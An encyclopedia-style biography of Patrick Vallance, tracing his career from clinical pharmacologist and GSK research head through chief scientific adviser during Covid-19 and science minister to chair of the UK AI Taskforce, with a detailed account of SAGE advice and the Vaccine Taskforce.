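# Patrick Vallance: from chief scientific adviser and science minister to chair of the UK AI Taskforce

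## Vallance's career and the offices he has held

Patrick Vallance is a British physician and scientist who chairs the AI Taskforce, the unit that directs and carries out the UK government's strategy on artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham appointed him on 24 July 2026, days after Vallance left office as science minister. He had worked for about four decades in medicine, drug research and government but had spent little of that time on AI, so it is unclear how far his record indicates what the taskforce will do.

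Burnham cited Vallance's "track record of delivery" in the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Vallance built that record in posts with very different powers. He spent five years advising ministers as chief scientific adviser, an official post, and two years as science minister, but he chairs the taskforce as neither an official nor a minister.

### Medicine and the drug industry

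Vallance was born in Essex in 1960 and qualified as a doctor in 1984 at St George's, a London medical school. He taught there from 1986 to 1995 and specialised in clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs act in people. His best-known research showed that the lining of human arteries steadily releases nitric oxide, which keeps them open. *Neuronal Nitric Oxide Synthase and Human Vascular Regulation* recounts that blood flow through volunteers' resting forearms fell when his team infused a drug that blocks production of the gas.

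Vallance moved to University College London (UCL) as a professor in 1995 and became head of medicine there in 2002. He also treated patients as an NHS consultant. His later research used large databases of electronic health records, according to *Lord Vallance*, the government's biography of him, so he had worked with patient data well before he held any public office.

In May 2006 he left academia to become head of drug discovery at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), one of the largest British drug companies. He rose to senior vice president and, in 2012, to president of research and development, with a seat on the board. Regulators approved new GSK medicines for cancer, asthma and HIV while he was in charge. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, credits him with promoting partnerships between industry and universities and with continuing the search for antibiotics and drugs for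 tropical diseases, two fields where companies have often struggled to make money.

Vallance had ties to government in these years. From 2009 to 2016 he sat on the board of the office that coordinates publicly funded health research, and he belonged to a group in which ministers and drug companies discussed policy.

### Chief scientific adviser, 2018 to 2023

The government announced in November 2017 that Vallance would become Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the official who gives the Prime Minister and Cabinet independent scientific advice. Rutter (2017) reported in *Civil service appoints GSK research head as chief scientific adviser* that the previous permanent holder, Mark Walport, had left to run UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI, then a new public body, distributes most government research grants. Vallance took a large pay cut. Gibney (2017) put his base salary at GSK at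 £780,000 and the advertised range for the government job at £160,000 to £180,000. She also noted that he would be the third consecutive chief scientific adviser from the biomedical sciences.

Vallance became the government's chief scientific adviser in April 2018. In that post he ran the Government Office for Science and led the civil service's scientists and engineers. He pressed the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate recruitment scheme, to take more people with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance made science minister as Starmer calls in external experts* reports that they made up half of the new intake in 2023. It also quotes Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, who said such changes inside the civil service meant Vallance "may go down as the most influential government chief scientific adviser" to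 date.

In 2021 Vallance took on a second title, National Technology Adviser. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Prime Minister's plans to make the UK a global science superpower* (2021) dates the announcement to 21 June. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Sir Patrick Vallance FRS FMedSci HonFREng* gives 2020, but the Academy of Medical Sciences was responding to the announcement as it happened, so 2021 is the safer date. The role put him in charge of a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office, alongside a National Science and Technology Council chaired by the Prime Minister. This early attempt to steer technology policy from the centre of government gave him experience of a central unit five years before the AI Taskforce.

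The public knows Vallance mainly from the Covid-19 pandemic, when he stood beside Prime Minister Boris Johnson at televised briefings. He also led meetings of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that gives the government scientific advice in a crisis, and helped create the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured the country's vaccines.

### Between government posts, 2023 to 2024

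Vallance left at the end of his five-year term, in spring 2023, and took on a number of part-time roles. He had already joined the board of the Natural History Museum in October 2022 and went on to chair it, a plan the museum had announced while he was still in government. He was also a non-executive director of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

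Vallance needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for paid outside work. The committee vetted jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials, and its letters give the fullest account of his work in this period. The first cleared him to advise Singapore's National Research Foundation on health and biomedical research. Because of his seniority, ACOBA required him to wait three months after leaving office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2023).

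A second role, at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, is more relevant to his present job. The institute advises governments around the world, with a strong emphasis on technology. ACOBA's second *Business Appointment Application* (2023) records that Vallance told the committee his main objective there would be a practical plan for how governments must change to make use of the technological revolution. The committee barred him from lobbying the UK government on the institute's behalf for two years after he left Crown service. The institute's *General Sir Nick Carter and Sir Patrick Vallance* (2024) announced him as a "Strategic Counsellor" on 26 February 2024.

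Three months later he wrote the foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report on health data. The report backed a National Data Trust, through which the NHS would share anonymised patient records with approved researchers. In support of its proposal, the institute estimated that the trust could generate £2 billion for the NHS and the wider economy (*Harness data as a healthcare asset to drive innovation*, 2024). The foreword is evidence that Vallance saw public-sector data as a resource for innovation before he became a minister.

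His closest contact with AI as a business came through Isomorphic Laboratories, a London company that uses AI to discover drugs. It is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and grew out of Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind. In February 2024 Isomorphic offered Vallance a paid, part-time post advising on AI-enabled drug design and on dealings with medicines regulators. He told ACOBA that the approach was still unproven. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2024) cleared the post and, unusually, exempted his dealings with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency from the lobbying ban, because his expertise and contacts in drug regulation came from his career in industry. ACOBA published such letters once a post had begun or become public, so the letter's appearance by June 2024 suggests that the appointment went ahead. If so, it lasted at most a few months before he entered government.

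According to the same letter, the Cabinet Office told the committee that AI-enabled drug research had not been a focus of the chief scientific adviser's role. Vallance knew DeepMind from his time at GSK, however, and he consulted Isomorphic for a review of technology regulation that he led near the end of his term. This record shows an informed interest in AI, particularly in medicine, but not experience of building AI systems or running them in public services.

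### Labour peer and minister, 2024 to 2026

During the 2024 election campaign, Vallance backed Great British Energy, Labour's plan for a publicly owned energy company. Labour won, and on 5 July the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, made him science minister, although he had never stood for election.

By convention, British ministers must belong to Parliament so that it can question them, but they can sit in the unelected House of Lords. Most members of the Lords hold life peerages, which the monarch grants on the prime minister's recommendation, so a prime minister can bring an outsider into government within days. Times Higher Education's *Sir Patrick Vallance joins Labour government as science minister* (2024) reported that Vallance had been promised a peerage along with the job. He became Baron Vallance of Balham on 17 July and took his seat on the Labour benches the next day. Starmer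 used the same route to appoint James Timpson, the head of a shoe-repair and key-cutting chain, as prisons minister and the barrister Richard Hermer as attorney general.

The arrangement gives a government access to expertise that few MPs have, but makes the minister somewhat less accountable. Voters cannot remove a peer, and colleagues who are MPs have to answer questions in the Commons chamber on behalf of a minister in the Lords.

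Vallance was a minister of state, the middle ministerial rank, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under a secretary of state who sat in the Cabinet. Rishi Sunak's government had created DSIT in 2023. The Henry Royce Institute noted that this put research and innovation under a single department for the first time. DSIT was also responsible for UKRI and the AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests advanced AI models for serious risks. On 6 September 2025 Vallance took a second post in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and his title expanded to cover nuclear power as well as science, innovation and research.

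Vallance resigned in July 2026 as Burnham prepared to take over from Starmer. UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham* gives 20 July as the end date for both ministerial posts, while the government's biography gives 22 July. Burnham's government abolished DSIT the same month. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reported that responsibility for the AI Security Institute passed to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), a new central office that also houses the AI Taskforce.

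### Timeline

| Dates | Post | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1995 | Teacher and researcher, St George's | Academic |
| 1995–2006 | Professor, UCL; head of medicine from 2002 | Academic |
| 2006–2017 | GSK; president of research and development from 2012 | Company executive |
| April 2018–April 2023 | Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Civil servant |
| June 2021–2023 | National Technology Adviser | Civil servant |
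| 2023–July 2024 | Chair, Natural History Museum | Non-executive |
| From February 2024 | Strategic Counsellor, Tony Blair Institute | Paid, part-time |
| July 2024–July 2026 | Minister of State, DSIT | Minister in the Lords |
| September 2025–July 2026 | Minister of State, Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Minister in the Lords |
| From 24 July 2026 | Chair, AI Taskforce; chair, Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor | Appointed chair |

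### Adviser, minister and chair

When Vallance was appointed chief scientific adviser in 2017, he said it was an honour "to join the Civil Service", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GSK head of research confirmed as new government chief scientist*. Civil servants must serve whichever party governs with the same impartiality, and he served four Conservative prime ministers before joining a Labour government. Wonkhe's *The unofficial reintroduction to Patrick Vallance* reports that he told the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the adviser's job was to give advice based on evidence rather than his opinion as a scientist.

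An adviser can press a case and has access to the Prime Minister, but cannot order a department to act, and ministers remain responsible for the decisions. Vallance wanted to keep these roles separate, and complained in his pandemic diary that ministers tried to "make the science give the answers rather than them making the decisions". Parliament can also question an adviser about the advice. At a farewell hearing in May 2023, the chair of the Commons science committee said Vallance had appeared before it more often than any previous chief scientific adviser (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

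A minister takes decisions within a department's powers and budget and must defend them in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records Vallance answering a Conservative peer's question about AI legislation in the Lords on 21 July 2025. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) transcribes a session in March 2026 in which he gave evidence beside his secretary of state, Liz Kendall. Ministers also accept collective responsibility, which means that they support the government's agreed policy in public whatever they argued for in private. Vallance's own views are therefore hard to infer, because what he said about AI between 2024 and 2026 was government policy, which he may or may not have chosen himself.

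The title of chair carries no statutory power and no automatic duty to answer to Parliament, so its influence depends on the terms of the appointment and on how much attention the Prime Minister gives it. The July announcement says that Vallance reports directly to Burnham, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. It does not give a salary, working hours or length of term for the chair.

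Governments often fill such roles by direct ministerial appointment, in which a minister picks someone without an open competition. The terms vary widely. In 2024 DSIT used this route to appoint Matt Clifford, who was unpaid, to write a plan for AI, and to appoint an interim chair of its broadband agency on £80,000 a year pro rata, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). In December 2025 an MP asked for the pay, time commitment and end date of every such appointment in the department, and a minister replied with a list, which Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) reproduces. It is not clear from the announcement whether Vallance holds his post on this basis.

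Vallance keeps his seat in the Lords, where he can speak and vote. He no longer answers for the government, which is now Narayan's job. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, sent her questions about AI safety to the minister rather than to the chair of the taskforce (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

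## How he advised the government during Covid-19

Vallance's pandemic work is the best-documented part of his career, because the Covid-19 Inquiry, the statutory public inquiry into the UK's handling of the pandemic, has questioned him about it at length. The Inquiry takes sworn evidence and reports in modules. Vallance responded to more than 650 questions for Module 2, on political decision-making, in his *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023). The transcript of his day of oral evidence, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *20 November 2023* (2023), quotes private notes he wrote in the evenings.

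Vallance's notes are good evidence of what he thought on a given night but weaker evidence of what other people meant. He described them as instant reflections that helped him clear his head, and said he had sometimes disagreed with an entry two days after writing it. He wrote the notes on the first months of 2020 afterwards.

### How evidence reached ministers

The data SAGE depended on were poor in early 2020. Its scientists struggled to find out how many people were in hospital or intensive care with Covid-like illness, and at first did not know how infections were distributed around the country. Vallance wrote that they were to some degree "flying blind". SAGE repeatedly asked for a survey of infection in the general population. In April 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, said it could not run one, and the Office for National Statistics offered to do it.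 Data improved from late April, but many figures were still days or weeks out of date.

Modellers used the data to build scenarios through a SAGE subgroup called SPI-M, where teams from several universities compared their results and discussed why they differed. Each scenario showed what would follow from a set of assumptions and was not a prediction. For some scenarios, the modellers deliberately assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, to show what might happen if the country did nothing.

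Vallance co-chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. He usually summarised each discussion at the end and asked whether anyone wanted to challenge the summary. The agreed version went into the minutes, which were SAGE's formal advice. Vallance said this "consensus" was not a compromise. If the possible answers ran from A to F, he explained, the minutes would set out why A or B was more likely than E or F, and how confident the participants were. He also invited an observer to watch for groupthink and held smaller sessions on questions such as "what are we missing", though he accepted that groupthink could still have occurred.

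The minutes went to government departments and to COBR, the committee ministers use to manage emergencies. Vallance and Whitty briefed ministers in person, often daily. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he might spend 45 minutes in Downing Street in the morning and not return until the next day. He was not present for much of the discussion that turned advice into policy.

Uncertainty could be lost at several points as scientific advice passed to ministers. Officials sometimes asked SPI-M for more precision than any model could give, and changed the question within days. Between March and May 2020 the government replaced its usual emergency structure with four ministerial groups, and Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice was reaching these groups. He later argued that SAGE needs a single, constant "docking point" in government.

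The system also relied on two people to convey the work of hundreds. Several witnesses told the Inquiry that this was too heavy a burden. Vallance replied that ministers need one or two advisers they know and trust, and that groups of scientists could not just turn up to talk to the Prime Minister. On 20 September 2020 he and Whitty helped arrange a meeting between Boris Johnson and scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach. Vallance thought Johnson learned little from it except that it was hard to know what to do with so many dissenting voices.

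Vallance and Whitty disagreed about how quickly to impose restrictions. Whitty worried that restrictions would cause loneliness, poverty and untreated illness, while Vallance wanted to move sooner. In his notes, Vallance called Whitty "a delayer". He told the Inquiry that Whitty's caution was legitimate and sometimes right, but that in March 2020 they should have acted earlier. The two men worked through the evidence together so that ministers would hear consistent advice. Vallance says this advice included the range of scientific opinion, but the approach may have made their own disagreement harder for ministers to see.

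### March 2020 and "herd immunity"

In early March 2020 the government aimed to "flatten the curve", which meant slowing the virus enough for the NHS to cope, rather than trying to eliminate it. SAGE had been studying restrictions since early February, and Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, had calculated that people would need to cut their contacts by about 75%. The main question left was when to start the restrictions.

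At a press conference on 12 March, when the UK had recorded 456 cases and eight deaths, Vallance argued for introducing measures in stages. He said that if whole households isolated too early, most would not have the virus, and they might have to isolate again once people were "fed up". In a round of broadcast interviews the next morning, he told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that the aim was to reduce and broaden the peak of infections, not to suppress it completely, and also "to build up some degree of herd immunity".

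Herd immunity means that enough people are immune, through infection or vaccination, to stop a disease spreading easily. Scientists then thought about 60% of the population would need to be immune to Covid-19. No vaccine existed, so some listeners concluded that the government planned to let the virus spread until most people had caught it. In a letter dated the same day, 681 behavioural scientists and other academics challenged the government's approach.

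Vallance told the Inquiry that he regretted using the phrase and had explained a difficult idea "in a rather poor way". He denied that he or SAGE had ever recommended seeking herd immunity through infection. He said that some immunity was a by-product of flattening the curve, and that at the time he was advising that significant restrictions would be needed within days. He apologised to Whitty and senior decision-makers for the distraction. He thought the academics' letter had misunderstood what SAGE was already advising.

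The record supports much of this defence. SAGE had spent weeks working on ways to slow the virus, which would make little sense if it wanted rapid spread. But the misunderstanding had causes beyond one badly chosen phrase. Vallance had listed immunity among the "key things" to be done, and he accepted that his remarks the day before might have made it sound like a main goal. The plan also assumed that many people would be infected. SAGE's minutes were still unpublished, so the public could not check what it had advised.

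His answer on "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions, is less convincing. Vallance wrote that he did not use the term, that it did not appear in SAGE's minutes at the time and that it did not directly affect the advice. But his notes record Whitty raising "fatigue" as a reason not to start too early, and Vallance made a similar point in his remark about people getting fed up. He acknowledged that SAGE had discussed whether people would keep complying.

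New data on 13 March showed that the epidemic was larger and growing faster than SAGE had thought. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he argued that weekend for imposing much stricter measures immediately. He then heard that the Cabinet Secretary and the top official at the health department were "incandescent" that he had said so in a ministerial meeting. The health official later told him that the objection was to how he had raised it. On Monday 16 March Vallance suggested that London might need to lock down, and the meeting clearly rejected the idea. The government announced voluntary measures that day, and a mandatory lockdown followed a week later.

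Vallance believes lockdown came about a week too late. He thinks ministers might have decided a few days before that weekend if they had had better information, but finds it hard to imagine a much earlier decision. He blames missing data and the lack of plans for implementing restrictions. He also accepts that SAGE made a scientific error in believing it could judge the right moment to act, saying "it was an error to think that you could be that precise".

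He drew a rule from this that he repeated for the rest of the pandemic: act earlier, harder and more broadly "than you would like". The final phrase reflects his observation that everyone involved, including him, wanted to wait a little longer or do a little less. He accepted that restrictions cause definite harm, but argued that when infections are doubling quickly, waiting for certainty soon does more harm.

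### "Following the science"

Ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". Vallance was pleased at first because the phrase suggested that they were listening, but he soon came to see it as damaging. He told the Inquiry that there is rarely a single scientific view, and that how to weigh deaths against jobs or schooling is not a scientific question. He thought some ministers wanted "to sort of slightly hide behind this at times".

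SAGE sometimes filled gaps that others had left. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government argued in an expert report to the Inquiry that the government had put off decisions until the scientific case was overwhelming, and should have weighed that case earlier alongside other analysis. Vallance agreed. He had wanted an outside group of economists to publish advice as SAGE did, partly because the public could see the scientific case for restrictions but not the economic case against them. Simon Case, a senior Downing Street official, convened one meeting in June 2020, but the idea went no further. As Vallance understood it, the Treasury did not want such a group.

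Advisers also needed to know what ministers were trying to achieve. Vallance and his colleagues asked several times what level of infection or death the government would accept, but no minister gave a figure. The only fixed aim was to stop the NHS being overwhelmed. Vallance was still asking for a clearer aim in the last week of October 2020, though he added that people in every large organisation he had worked for complained that the strategy was unclear.

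In his notes, Vallance was blunt about Johnson's difficulty with numbers. He wrote that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" by models for schools and found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". In one entry he complained that officials had to take Johnson through material he had seen six hours earlier. Vallance was more generous in evidence, saying that Johnson had given up science at 15 but was unusually keen to have scientific advice, and sometimes misunderstood on purpose to test people. When a science adviser from another European country said on a call that the country's leader could not grasp exponential curves, the other advisers burst out laughing because they all had the same problem. Vallance thought the civil service was part of the problem too. Only 10% of Fast Stream entrants had science or technology degrees before he pressed the scheme to change.

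Ministers sometimes did not ask for advice. In August 2020 the government subsidised restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out, which Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, had proposed. Vallance said he learned of the scheme only when the government announced it. He would have advised that it was likely to spread the virus, because it paid people from different households to sit together indoors, and he told the Inquiry that it was "highly likely" to have increased deaths. The Inquiry later found that ministers had devised the scheme "in the absence of any scientific advice", the BBC reported.

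Sunak said in his statement that he did not recall anyone raising concerns about the scheme in ministerial meetings, including those that Vallance and Whitty attended. Vallance replied that they had repeatedly warned against reopening too many things at once, and that he would be surprised if any minister had not understood the risk. Both accounts could be true, because Vallance described general warnings about reopening and did not point to a meeting at which he had objected to the scheme itself.

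In the summer of 2020, Vallance wrote in a note that Downing Street wanted "the science altered" as it pushed to lift restrictions. He later told the Covid Inquiry that nobody had succeeded in changing the advice, and that he had refused when Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked him to change something.

### The briefing of 31 October 2020

By autumn the virus was spreading quickly again. In September SAGE advised further measures, and the options included a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Ministers chose a system of local tiers, which took effect on 14 October. Vallance and Whitty had warned beforehand that the minimum restrictions in the top tier were too weak to stop the epidemic growing and would not last long enough.

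Vallance's notes for the last week of October show Johnson changing position from day to day. On Sunday 25 October Johnson argued for letting the virus spread, and on Monday he wanted fast local lockdowns. On Friday 30 October Downing Street staff showed him a graph that had come directly from SPI-M without Vallance's knowledge. The graph was about three weeks old and set out a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a plausible bad outcome over the coming months without new restrictions. Vallance told the meeting not to rely on it and to look instead at SPI-M's six-week projections, which were more reliable and already "pretty grim".

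News of a planned lockdown leaked that night, and the government hurriedly called a press conference for Saturday. Vallance and Whitty waited for three or four hours while Johnson telephoned MPs. Vallance did not want to show the worst-case graph, because such scenarios are hard to explain on television. The reply came back that Johnson had seen it, so the public should too. Vallance gave in, showed the slide with heavy caveats and moved on to the six-week projections. Johnson remarked afterwards that Vallance had skipped over the graph rather quickly.

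The government did not publish some of the data behind the slides until 3 November, so for three days outsiders could not properly check figures that ministers had used to justify a national lockdown. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, responded publicly that "full transparency is vital" to public confidence. It wanted officials to publish data and sources when they used them in a briefing. Vallance agreed, but said the rushed press conference had caused the lapse and pointed out that SAGE had by then published more than 400 documents.

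In his oral evidence he went further and said "I think I made a mistake to agree to show it". He thought the slide's theoretical picture of the coming months had distracted from the stronger evidence about the next six weeks. He did not think the slide was wrong. SPI-M had approved it and stood by it as a worst case, although the scenario later changed, as such scenarios do when new data arrive.

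Before the second lockdown began on 5 November, SPI-M estimated that between 50,000 and 63,000 people in England were catching the virus each day. About 340 people a day were dying with Covid-19 on their death certificates, compared with 51 on 16 March, when ministers had moved towards the first lockdown. Vallance thought the second lockdown came too late and that ministers had taken longer to decide on it than on the first. He suggested that the NHS could by then treat more Covid patients, and that ministers had become "inured" to the virus and its effects.

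### What the Inquiry found

In her Module 2 report, published in November 2025, Inquiry chair Baroness Hallett described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), she concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. In its November newsletter, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) also criticised a lack of information and urgency at the start.

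The Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report attributes about 23,000 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, to delay in imposing a lockdown, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025). The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast infections were growing and how far people would have cut their contacts under an earlier lockdown, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a count. It covers the whole delay and does not show how much of it was due to scientists, officials or ministers.

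Scientific advisers share some of the responsibility. The BBC's coverage of the report noted that key advisers had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it. Vallance had admitted this in 2023. Whitty also told the Inquiry that the response was too slow at first (The Irish Times, *UK Covid-19 inquiry*, 2023).

The report recommends recruiting SAGE's experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Vallance had already conceded that people under pressure tend to turn to advisers they know, and that this had happened at the beginning. The UK government has since published a formal response to the report's 19 recommendations.

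Some critics think Hallett was too easy on the scientists. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that she did not ask why advisers had failed to challenge faulty assumptions, including those about behavioural fatigue and infection without symptoms. Vallance said in evidence that SAGE was considering infection without symptoms from its first meeting in January 2020 but did not know how common it was. The complaint is stronger when applied to the timing of restrictions, because SAGE believed it could time them precisely despite having procedures for challenging its own thinking.

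### His working habits

Vallance was willing to restrict contact on incomplete evidence because infections were multiplying, but he did not apply his rule about acting early to drugs. When ministers wanted to try unproven Covid drugs, he and Whitty insisted on clinical trials. He thought that using drugs without a trial could harm patients without showing doctors what worked. One trial, RECOVERY, found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients, and it also showed which drugs did not work. Vallance recalled that pressure to give vitamin D to the whole population ended in a trial instead.

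He pressed for publication more consistently. He asked for SAGE's minutes and papers to be released, was initially refused, and had the backlog published by May 2020. He also wanted modellers to publish their code, though he could not force them to, and wanted the government to release all the data on its internal Covid dashboard, which some officials resisted. His notes record that the Department for Education and the Cabinet Office became wary of asking SAGE questions because it would publish the answers. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that such problems were "bumps in the road", and that ministers could have a short delay before publication to consider their options. He also made an exception for national security.

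He was careful to keep scientific advice separate from government decisions, even when he disliked the decisions. In 2021 SAGE's behavioural science group removed a section of policy options from a draft paper, which he thought was right. He objected when members of the group commented on policy in the press. His own appearances beside ministers at briefings made the separation less clear, since they could lend his authority to policies he had not chosen. He thought the briefings did slightly more good than harm, but admitted he had no evidence for this.

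Operational work was also outside his role, but he kept out of it less strictly. In the spring of 2020 SAGE set up a group on care homes because its members felt that nobody was doing urgent work there. On 12 April he emailed a senior Cabinet Office official with his concerns about how the country would organise testing and contact tracing. He felt that everyone had agreed more testing was needed but nobody had created anything to deliver it. He favoured a dedicated unit with "clear accountability and empowered leadership", an approach he had helped to set out in a 2019 paper, "How to run a mission".

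## The Vaccine Taskforce and whether its method suits AI

Vallance wanted a dedicated unit for vaccines, and the Vaccine Taskforce grew out of a proposal he made in March 2020. Burnham's government presents it as a model for the AI Taskforce, so it matters why the vaccine unit worked and how much of its success was due to Vallance.

### How it began

Vallance was discussing vaccines before the UK had a confirmed case of Covid-19. On 22 January 2020 he emailed Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical research charity Wellcome, about mRNA vaccines, then an unproven technology. These vaccines carry instructions for making part of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. He began bringing research funders together the same month. By March he and Whitty had obtained £30 million for early research, some of which went to a vaccine project at the University of Oxford.

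The health department, DHSC, was responsible for vaccines but had little capacity to spare. Vallance argued that the government could not buy a Covid vaccine the way it bought flu jabs, because companies still had to develop one and find factories to make it. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message he sent on 24 March asking Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, to support a taskforce. "It can't all just sit in DHSC", Vallance wrote. Cummings replied, "Defo. Will support whatever you want". By the next day the Cabinet Secretary had agreed that the business department, BEIS, would lead the work, and Jones, its science director, began setting up the taskforce.

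Jones calls the taskforce Vallance's idea, though others had similar ideas. On 21 March the head of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, had asked whether the government could use a manufacturing taskforce it was assembling. Vallance won support across government within days and designed much of the taskforce, following his 2019 principles for running missions.

At first the taskforce had two boards. Jones led a programme board of officials, and Vallance chaired a board of outside experts that first met on 3 April. Its members included the head of the medicines regulator, the Oxford vaccine scientist Sarah Gilbert and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent 30 years investing in biotechnology. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, announced the taskforce on 17 April. By the end of the month Oxford had a deal with the drug company AstraZeneca.

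The boards could advise and coordinate but not negotiate for the country. On 25 April Bingham warned Vallance that universities were arranging their own manufacturing contracts without specialist help. Some were considering partners that would make the vaccine abroad, where governments might block exports. Vallance agreed that the taskforce needed a budget and a stronger role, and on 5 May Johnson chose Bingham to chair an expanded taskforce.

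### How it worked under Bingham

The *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists her conditions for accepting: a clear mandate, a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She took no pay, and the government held no open competition for the post. Johnson gave her three aims: to secure vaccines for the UK, to see that vaccines were shared fairly around the world, and to prepare the country for another pandemic.

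Bingham recruited the industry specialists, while Nick Elliott, a former army officer from the Ministry of Defence, built the civil service team. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) counted the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff that December, 80 of them from outside the civil service. When Bingham arrived, officials had already asked a management consultancy to survey the world's vaccines and recommend which to buy. She thought the firm lacked the expertise and gave the job to a group of drug developers under her deputy, Clive Dix.

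The direct line to the Prime Minister probably mattered more as a sign of support than as a way of running the taskforce. Bingham says she "did not, in truth, have a great deal of interaction" with Johnson, although he backed her throughout. She spoke to Sharma most weekends.

Faster spending approval had a more direct effect. BEIS cut its committee's review of large investments from four weeks to between seven and nine days. In September 2020 the Treasury raised the amount BEIS could commit to one investment from £70 million to £150 million. A new panel of four ministers considered anything larger, including all the vaccine contracts.

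Bingham could not spend public money herself. Ministers took the final decisions, and Elliott answered to the top official at BEIS for the taskforce's performance. Each investment needed a full business case, often more than 100 pages long. Bingham complained that the standard template had no section for the scientific case and that the Treasury took until September to endorse the overall budget.

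She also objected when the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, began a review in August 2020. She later wrote to its head that the review had distracted her team at a critical time and was "inadequate in its execution". The NAO found that the taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived and could not wait to compare every vaccine at once.

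### Buying before the trials had finished

The government normally buys a vaccine after the regulator has approved it. The taskforce instead signed contracts while trials were still running, because companies needed time to build up production and other countries were competing for the first doses. By 8 December 2020 the government had agreed to pay £914 million upfront under five contracts. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine was not approved, and two offered no refund. Four set no limit on what the government might pay if people harmed by a vaccine successfully sued its maker.

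In April 2020 BEIS knew of about 190 potential vaccines. It removed those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It then cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver. The taskforce prioritised 12 of these for detailed checks.

Bingham and Dix wanted the most promising vaccines of each main type. Traditional vaccines use a whole virus or proteins from it. Viral vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, while mRNA vaccines deliver the instructions directly. The newer types were quicker to develop but less proven. By December 2020 the government had signed contracts for five vaccines and non-binding agreements for two more:

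| Developer | Type | Doses | Position in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | Contract, August |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | Contract, September |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | Contract, October |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Contract, October |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | Contract, November |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 60 million | Non-binding, July |
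| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | Non-binding, August |

The National Audit Office put the expected cost of the five contracts at £2.9 billion for 267 million doses. All seven deals would cost £3.7 billion for 357 million doses. In its report on 2020, the UK Vaccine Taskforce said it had put Pfizer ahead of Moderna because Moderna's doses were likely to arrive up to four months later.

### The odds of success

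At the first meeting of the expert board, Bingham asked how likely any one vaccine was to work. The answer was about 15% for a vaccine already in clinical trials and 10% or less for one at an earlier stage. These were poor odds for a single vaccine, but buying several raised the chance that at least one would work.

If each vaccine has a probability *p* of success, it has a probability 1 − *p* of failure. If the results are independent, the probability that all seven fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself seven times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

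1 − (1 − *p*)⁷

With *p* at 0.15 this gives about 68%, and with *p* at 0.30 it gives about 92%, so seven attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can together have a good chance of producing at least one success.

The vaccines' chances of success were not fully independent, though. Nobody had ever developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus, so they might all fail. Most of the seven also targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface, and some used the same technology. Choosing different types of vaccine did more to reduce this overlap than to reduce the risk that no vaccine would work.

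A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 50% chance that no vaccine could work against the virus, and that otherwise each of the seven had an independent 30% chance. Each vaccine would still have a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 68% to 46%. In June 2020, BEIS gave an appropriately wide range of 26% to 77% for the chance of developing a vaccine, receiving it on time and successfully deploying it.

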